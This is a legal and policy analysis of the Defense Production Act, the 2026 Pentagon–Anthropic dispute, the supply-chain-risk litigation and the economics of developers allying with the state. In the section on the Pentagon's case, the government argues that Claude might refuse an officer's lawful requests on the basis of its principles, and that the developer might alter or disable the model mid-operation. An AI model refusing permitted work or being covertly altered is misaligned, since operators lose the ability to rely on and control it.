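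The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order, concluding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". No appeals court ruled on the dispute, because investigators got into the phones by other means. As Rozenshtein observes, the Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple, since Congress wrote it to compel production. Judges may still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

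An order to retrain a model would also raise a First Amendment question, because the government cannot force people or companies to express views they reject. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, like choosing what a newspaper prints, an order to remove its safeguards could compel speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation by online platforms as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

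The government could reply that it is buying a tool for its own staff, and that nobody would read the output of a classified system as Anthropic's opinion. This argument is reasonable, and probably stronger for a model that sorts satellite images than for one that advises people on whether an operation is justified. The question is unsettled, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the First Amendment alone.

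An order to retrain a model would be hard to enforce even if the government won in court. The company would have to obey, but its researchers could resign. The results of training are also uncertain enough that a judge would have trouble telling an honest failure from a halfhearted attempt. Of the three demands, retraining has the weakest legal support and is the hardest to enforce against an unwilling company.

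### Taking the model instead

If a developer won't retrain its model, officials might prefer to take the weights and do the work themselves. Title II of the original DPA let the president do something like this by requisitioning property needed for national defense and compensating the owner. Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and has never restored it.

The Supreme Court had already limited what a president can do without such a statute. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

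The DPA's requisition power was still in force at the time, but Truman hadn't used it. His lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. In a concurrence that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when he acts against its will.

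By that measure, an order to seize model weights would be on weak legal ground today, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it expire. A president could argue that Congress's silence since 1953 isn't a prohibition, and that an actual war strengthens his hand as commander in chief, but Truman made a similar wartime argument about steel for weapons and lost. The government can still issue valid Title I orders under the decision, since Congress has authorized those, but it has to keep within what Title I allows.

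Two other mobilization laws still let the government take over the plant of a manufacturer that refuses a compulsory order. One, in the Selective Service Act, covers articles and materials for the armed forces. The other applies when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress wrote both with factories in mind. A government lawyer could argue that a data center is a plant and model weights are a product, but that would be an aggressive use of laws that presidents have not used for decades.

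Emergency economic powers don't fill the gap either. Declaring a national emergency gives the president only the powers that Congress has provided for emergencies. The broadest of these come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him "direct and compel" certain transactions. This applies only if the threat comes largely from abroad and a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property.

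Officials might find that interest in a developer's foreign investors or customers. They could then block investments or overseas sales, which would hurt the company but wouldn't force it to give the Pentagon a model. The 1977 law allows confiscation during armed hostilities, but only of property belonging to foreign people, organizations or countries involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. After the tariff ruling, a court would probably be wary of interpreting the law as granting power over domestic AI companies.

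### The law in December 2026

Title I is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress sets an expiry date for most of the Act and has recently extended it a few months at a time.

| Extension | Became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law for 2026 | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law for 2027 | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

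The Act expired on September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and Title I lapsed for about six weeks before the first extension. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions that fall. The Act was back in force by the time Hegseth made his threat in February.

The latest extension, a single sentence in the stopgap bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the expiration date and leaves Title I otherwise as it was. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap. Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March. Since the last two stopgap funding laws extended the DPA, the next one probably will too, but a second lapse is possible. A lapse would end the power to compel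 a developer, but a few sections of the Act never expire, including the liability shield and the section behind the antitrust defense.

The main proposal for a longer extension is H.R. 7688, which would keep the Act in force until September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's threat. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Davidson proposed adding the bill's text to the next defense authorization bill.

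The bill would strike the words "or appropriate" from Title I's main grant of power, so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defense. It would raise the title's maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also require an emergency, which could be a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

The Congressional Research Service says the emergency requirement may limit all of Title I. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) supports a narrower reading, because it adds the requirement to a subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order to one developer for one military customer might not involve such control. Even on the broader reading, the limit would be modest, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves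 and dozens are usually in effect.

The bill would also let officials waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I, which could make compulsion easier. A developer's rights to refuse an order are in the regulations, so if AI counts as a critical technology, this clause would give officials a firmer basis for setting those rights aside.

Critics want Congress to go further. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have made the law a general tool for intervening in the economy. Supporters reply that a government can't foresee every shortage, so a power limited to known emergencies would fail in an unfamiliar one. The pandemic is a good example, since few people in 1950 would have listed test kits as a defense need. But that example involves a shortage, so it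 offers less support for using the Act to change the terms on which a company sells.

### Why a threat can be enough

Hegseth's threat could have an effect even without a court victory. If he had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because refusing carried criminal penalties, and within days asked a judge to suspend the order. The company might have won, but it would have had to decide in a hurry, and a loss could have set a precedent for every developer. A negotiated compromise can therefore look attractive even to a company that thinks it has the better legal argument.

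The threat also takes the government little effort. An official who only mentions the Act doesn't have to choose which part of it to invoke, make written findings or defend them to a judge. Being vague helps the government, since a company that doesn't know whether it will have to accept new terms or retrain its model has to prepare for both. Baker similarly says of the Act in general that potential authority can be enough to get a result through consultation.

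A reasonable argument for this kind of pressure is that most suppliers will cooperate early if they know the government can compel them, so the government rarely has to use the power. Contracts stay voluntary in form, and the military gets what it needs without months of litigation. The objection is that a company may give up more than the law requires, and the public may never find out why.

The government also has reasons to avoid a court test. A ruling against it could narrow a statute that the Pentagon relies on for hundreds of thousands of ordinary purchases. Its position in February was also awkward, because Hegseth was threatening both to compel Anthropic's help on the grounds that its technology was essential and to label the company a supply-chain risk. A judge could have asked why the military needed to compel access to a product it considered unsafe.

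A threat to compel a developer is weaker when other suppliers are willing. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. This isolated Anthropic but also made it harder to argue that the country couldn't manage without Claude. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the administration excluded the company instead of compelling it.

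## What happens to a developer that refuses: the Anthropic case

Anthropic is the only leading developer publicly known to have refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, so its case is the best available evidence of what happens to a developer that refuses. The government called the company a national security risk, told every agency to stop using its products and tried to stop defense contractors from dealing with it at all. Two federal courts then disagreed on whether that response was legal, partly because they applied different statutes.

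### From negotiation to exclusion

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explains that in such warfare, a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch the strike itself.

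Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The emails stayed respectful, according to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

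The two sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He didn't say the models were unsafe. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act instead.

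Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers it depends on.

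Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Treasury, Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no military role, turned down a pending request to use Claude.

The formal findings came afterward. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

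### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth invoked two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared global supply chains would let enemies slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies to agencies across the government and defines risk more broadly.

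| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
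| Other required steps | Consultation, an intelligence risk assessment, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can come afterward if the need is urgent |
| What it bars | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

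Neither statute lets the government forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with an excluded company. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his announcement, but he never withdrew it.

### The Pentagon's case for exclusion

The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, so Claude may decline an officer's lawful request if it conflicts with them. Nobody can reliably predict these refusals by inspecting the model's weights. The military also has to keep replacing its models to stay current, and each replacement reflects new training decisions by Anthropic.

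The right to sue a supplier for breach of contract is little help to a commander who needs the software to work in the middle of an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told a judge the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Michael also cited the executive who had questioned a military use of Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably wonder what the company would do if it objected more strongly.

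The Pentagon's dependence on Claude made this worse. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so canceling Anthropic's direct contract would have left the model in those products. A designation also covers subcontracts. For similar reasons, a hospital might replace a ventilator maker that disapproved of some of its treatments and redesigned the machine every few months, without needing to prove that the maker planned to harm anyone.

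This is a good argument for changing suppliers, but it less clearly justifies a formal finding against Anthropic. The company can't access Claude once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other developers also train their models to decline some requests, so the Pentagon's case depended on its loss of trust in Anthropic.

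### The spring rulings

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on March 9 because no single court could hear the whole dispute. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

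Lin couldn't suspend the Section 4713 designation, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do so. The three judges put the military's needs during an "active military conflict" ahead of one company's financial loss, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The April order covered only the period while the case was pending, so it didn't settle whether the exclusion was lawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who took part in that order, dissented from the final decision in September.

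The judges could reasonably treat the remaining loss as limited, since Lin's injunction had already blocked the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. But fighting can last for months, and a supplier is less likely to get quick relief in court while it continues. For the rest of the spring and summer, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon kept it out of new defense work.

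### The August judgment for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that under the Pentagon's reading, a vendor could become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on particular contract terms.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. He had written that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. Nor did he explain in his six letters to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered, as the statute requires. One obvious alternative was to use the normal procurement process to stop buying Anthropic's products, which Amodei had offered to help with.

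Lin ruled that due process required the government to give Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. The company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it might disable Claude during an operation. The government argued that national security required it to act first, but Lin saw no evidence of urgency. The Pentagon controlled when it installed any new version, so it could have waited.

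Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin wasn't persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years and no one at the Pentagon had called them a supply-chain risk until after the disagreement became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed, which suggested to Lin that accepting the terms wouldn't have removed the supposed danger.

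The government's lawyers also pointed to a memorandum Amodei had sent his staff on February 27. In it he called OpenAI's safety arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. But the news article that made the memorandum public was dated March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, so the memorandum can't explain his decision.

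Anthropic didn't win everything. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action and, on some claims, for agencies that had taken only interim steps. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

### The September decision for the government

Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges had seemed skeptical of Anthropic's case at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 on September 25. Trump appointed both. George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who dissented.

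The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". In the statute, it ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Katsas, writing for the majority, gave the word its ordinary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. He took "deny", later in the definition, to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks is manipulating the product so as to deny its function.

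The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also reports that, in response to the company's point that it has no remote off switch, the majority said Anthropic influences Claude through the training of each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over less intrusive measures such as examining every contractor's use of Claude.

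Henderson thought the surrounding words limited the meaning of "manipulate". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the items before it. She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the statute did not cover Anthropic because the company had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

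The text gives the majority's reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law, where the older one says "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But almost every software company arranges or controls how its product works, and many prohibit some uses. Under the majority's definition, a vendor that locked an account over an unpaid bill might qualify as a supply-chain risk. The requirement to find exclusion necessary would still offer some protection, though not much if judges readily accept a secretary's reasons. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when statements from Congress pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading isn't frivolous, but Henderson's seems a better fit for a law about supply-chain security.

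The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting materials on March 19, the company had responded, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. The majority reasoned that since Anthropic had made its case and lost, an earlier chance wouldn't have helped. But it might have, because an official who has publicly announced a "final" decision may be harder to persuade than one who hasn't yet decided.

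### Can both courts be right?

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, which has the narrower definition. The disagreement over speech is harder to explain by the wording of the statutes.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only when they failed, and the majority thought his insults mattered less than his repeated demand for unrestricted lawful use. Henderson didn't reach the speech question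 because she thought the statute settled the case.

The sequence of events partly supports the majority. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and made it depend on the contract term, so a private refusal might well have led to exclusion from Pentagon work. That doesn't explain why the government also cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with the company. Those measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit. The contract dispute may therefore have led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, while anger at the company's public stance led to the wider punishment. Michael's memorandum suggests that the two motives overlapped, since he complained in it about both the contract terms and the press coverage.

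### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives secretaries "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had wrongly skipped advance notice and that the decision conflicted with Lin's.

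The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed decisions favoring the executive branch. But full-court rehearings are rare, and those three cases don't show how many similar petitions the court turned down. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Section 4713 exclusion stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

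### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's documented losses are much smaller than those it feared. After the designation, the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts, according to the case summary for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. One business partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

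Other customers hesitated but did not necessarily leave. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms advised defense contractors that they might be better off reconsidering their relationship with the company. Before Lin issued her injunction, many contractors were already looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

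Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and put its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Both figures are forecasts the company made in its own lawsuit, so they deserve some caution. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the spring. Lin gave that evidence little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. How revenue would have changed without the injunction cannot be observed.

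The estimate shows that the most important part of the threat was Hegseth's order to contractors. A loss of several billion dollars in one year would have been many times the value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, so most of it would have had to come from other customers. The order could have caused a loss that large, but it was the part of the punishment that the government's lawyers didn't defend. The Section 4713 exclusion probably costs Anthropic much less, though the label may still put off customers who have no legal reason to avoid the company.

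Some agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and around that time the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, reportedly began deploying the model. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable security risk. It could argue that testing a model for cyber defense is less risky than relying on it in combat, and that different offices may weigh the risk differently.

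### What other suppliers can infer

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government. The supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Alan Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act appears earlier. The number of briefs suggests that people well beyond Anthropic expect the ruling to affect them, though it doesn't show who is right.

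Technology trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because they couldn't tell what the government required of products made with Claude's help. They feared that the government could, without any findings or process, treat them as it had treated Anthropic. A group of 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. These groups have an interest in limiting the government's power over their industry, but the contractors' confusion is easy to believe because Hegseth had announced a ban that his lawyers later admitted he had no authority to impose.

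Under the majority's definition, a supplier's technical control of its product is a legal risk. If "manipulate" means arranging or controlling how a product works, the filters that OpenAI says it runs on its classified service could also fit the definition. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, but a future secretary might view it differently. Earlier approval didn't protect Anthropic, which had a security clearance.

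Suppliers may also conclude that keeping disagreements private is safer. The two courts gave conflicting answers about whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking out, and a company considering public criticism can't know which will be upheld on appeal. Keeping quiet avoids one possible cause of trouble but gives up public pressure that might help the company negotiate.

The government would say that some deterrence is useful because it encourages suppliers to settle their limits early. On this view, a developer that objects to lawful military work can say so before contractors build its model into weapons and intelligence systems, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. But Anthropic did disclose its limits early, and the Pentagon's demands changed later.

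There is little evidence so far that the largest firms are avoiding defense work, as the trade associations warned companies would. By May 1, about two months after the designation, the Pentagon had announced classified-network agreements with eight suppliers. The effect could be greater on smaller companies, which have less money for lawyers and no product like Mythos to draw officials back into negotiations. Anthropic could afford to wait 17 days for its first injunction and more than five months for the August judgment. A startup that depended on one defense contractor for most of its income might have run out of money before either ruling.

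## When a developer gains by allying with the state

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted broadly similar ones. A developer has to weigh the benefits of a deal against its drawbacks and against how the government might respond to a refusal. A simple inequality helps show which considerations matter most, though it can't predict what a particular company will do.

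### The inequality and a worked example

A developer that cares only about money accepts the state's terms when

R + B − C > −qD

R is revenue from the contract, and B is the value of any state protection that comes with it. C is the developer's loss from the alliance, for example when staff resign or customers leave. If the developer refuses, the government punishes it with probability q, causing damage worth D. Punishment here includes an exclusion that officials would call a security decision, because the financial effect on the developer is the same.

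Suppose that, in billions of dollars, R = 0.1, B = 0.5, C = 1.0 and D = 2.0. Accepting leaves the company $400 million worse off, because 0.1 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.4. Refusing has an expected cost of $2 billion times q, the chance of punishment. The two losses are equal when q is 0.2, so the company refuses if it thinks q is below 20 percent and accepts if it thinks q is higher. A company can therefore accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if the government had never asked.

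In general, the threshold for q is (C − R − B) / D. Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive it is:

| Change to the example | The company accepts if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| No contract revenue (R = 0) | 0.25 |
| No protection (B = 0) | 0.45 |
| Much smaller damage (D = 0.5) | 0.80 |
| Half the cost of alliance (C = 0.5) | Accepts even if q is zero |

Taking away the contract revenue hardly matters here, while reducing the damage matters a great deal.

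The inequality also assumes that a developer that accepts is safe from punishment. If the government might punish it anyway, with probability p, the developer should base its decision on q minus p. With p at 0.1, it accepts only if q is above 0.3. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, observed that a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will prevent the penalty, because people have no reason to give in if they will be punished anyway.

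The government gave Anthropic little assurance. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that when the company's lawyer asked for a promise of no further retaliation before the next hearing, a Justice Department lawyer replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue." Judge Lin found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. By contrast, the government hasn't publicly punished any developer that accepted its terms.

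### What changes the chance of punishment

A court ruling can change q because a penalty takes effect only if officials impose it and judges uphold it. Suppose the company in the example puts the chance that officials act at 0.6 and the chance that judges uphold the penalty at 0.5. Then q is 0.3, and the company accepts. If a ruling leads it to lower the second estimate to 0.25, q falls to 0.15 and it refuses. Lin's August judgment should have lowered q for a broad ban like Hegseth's, and the D.C. Circuit's September decision should have raised it for exclusion from Pentagon work.

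Winning in court doesn't undo all the damage, however. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant reputational harm" no matter how the litigation ends. It also said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

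War can raise or lower q. A military that depends on a product has reason not to punish its supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (March 2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and an analyst quoted by Semafor expected removing Claude to be "painful". But Trump's six-month phase-out let the Pentagon punish Anthropic while still using Claude against Iran. The D.C. Circuit then cited the fighting when it refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation. War seems to have raised q in this case.

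A willing rival also raises q, because the government loses less by excluding a supplier it can replace. Each developer's choice therefore depends on the others'. Suppose q is 0.1 if every developer refuses and 0.4 once one accepts. The company in the example would then prefer to refuse only if all the others did. Developers in this position might all have refused together, but refusing would have become too risky for the rest once one had signed. By Hegseth's deadline, xAI had agreed to supply classified systems.

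Having rival AI developers to buy from is good procurement for the government. In June, the Pentagon promised never again to be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

### How much is the contract worth?

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August 2026. The agreement's yearly maximum was about 0.1 percent of that.

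A fairer comparison is between one company's agreement and that company's own revenue. You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. On that basis, the share is about 0.15 percent. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only what it receives from the cloud provider, but the share would be small under any accounting method.

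The agreement mattered more when Anthropic signed it. The company's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so $100 million was then at least 1 percent of its revenue and perhaps several percent.

Anthropic also expected government work to grow. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in March that existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth more than $150 million a year. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also reports his estimate of more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026 and several billion dollars within five years. Even if that estimate is accurate, $500 million is only about 0.8 percent of the July run rate.

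A developer might accept a small contract today to improve its chances of winning much larger ones, an ordinary commercial motive that can be explained without state protection. A government contract can also help it sell to other customers. A bank that worries about security, for example, may be reassured that the military has vetted a supplier. Open's *The Claude War* lists legitimacy alongside revenue among what Anthropic gained from the Pentagon agreement. But current revenue alone doesn't explain why a developer would take large risks to satisfy the Pentagon.

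### The damage from refusing

The damage Anthropic feared was much larger than the contract. Paul Smith, its chief commercial officer, told the court that Anthropic had expected more than $100 million in future business from the partner that stopped using Claude in its Food and Drug Administration work. The dispute had also disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million combined. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut another from $10 million to $5 million.

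These cases add up to about $300 million, though a disrupted negotiation may still end in a sale. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, had to estimate how many customers would take the broadest view of the government's measures to reach "multiple billions". Some large companies did not take that view. In March, Fortune reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" and that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

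Anthropic itself told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. It had reason to reassure customers and to alarm the judge, but what it told customers is compatible with the estimate of billions, because the designation was narrow and the estimate also included Hegseth's much wider order.

The government can hurt a developer without calling it a supply-chain risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and redeployed them after the restrictions were lifted. There is no public proof that the restrictions were a response to the February dispute, and officials can have sound security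 reasons for controlling a powerful model. But an executive who saw two products withdrawn from the market would probably value good relations with Washington more.

### Staff, customers and foreign buyers

Staff opposition has changed a company's decision before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, and Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and can take their skills to a competitor. Some also leave over principle. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was objecting to commercial pressure, not military work.

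In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google took the unusual step of supporting a competitor, Anthropic, in court. Their employers signed classified agreements anyway. Google accepted terms that gave it no veto over lawful operations, eight years after backing away from Maven. Staff opposition therefore still hurts a developer, but it no longer seems to hurt Google enough to stop a deal.

Some consumers moved toward the company that refused. On February 28, the day after OpenAI signed its agreement, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US rankings, according to Lightsource. A burst of publicity can lift an app's download ranking, and many people who download a free app never pay for it. The ranking also doesn't separate people who left ChatGPT because of the Pentagon deal from those who were just curious about Claude.

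The revenue figures are also inconclusive, because growth was so fast that a gain or loss of even a billion dollars from the February decisions would be hard to detect. Anthropic's run rate was near $20 billion in early March and more than three times that by the end of July. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. One explanation You and Bye consider for the growth is that coding agents had become good enough for businesses to pay for them on a large scale.

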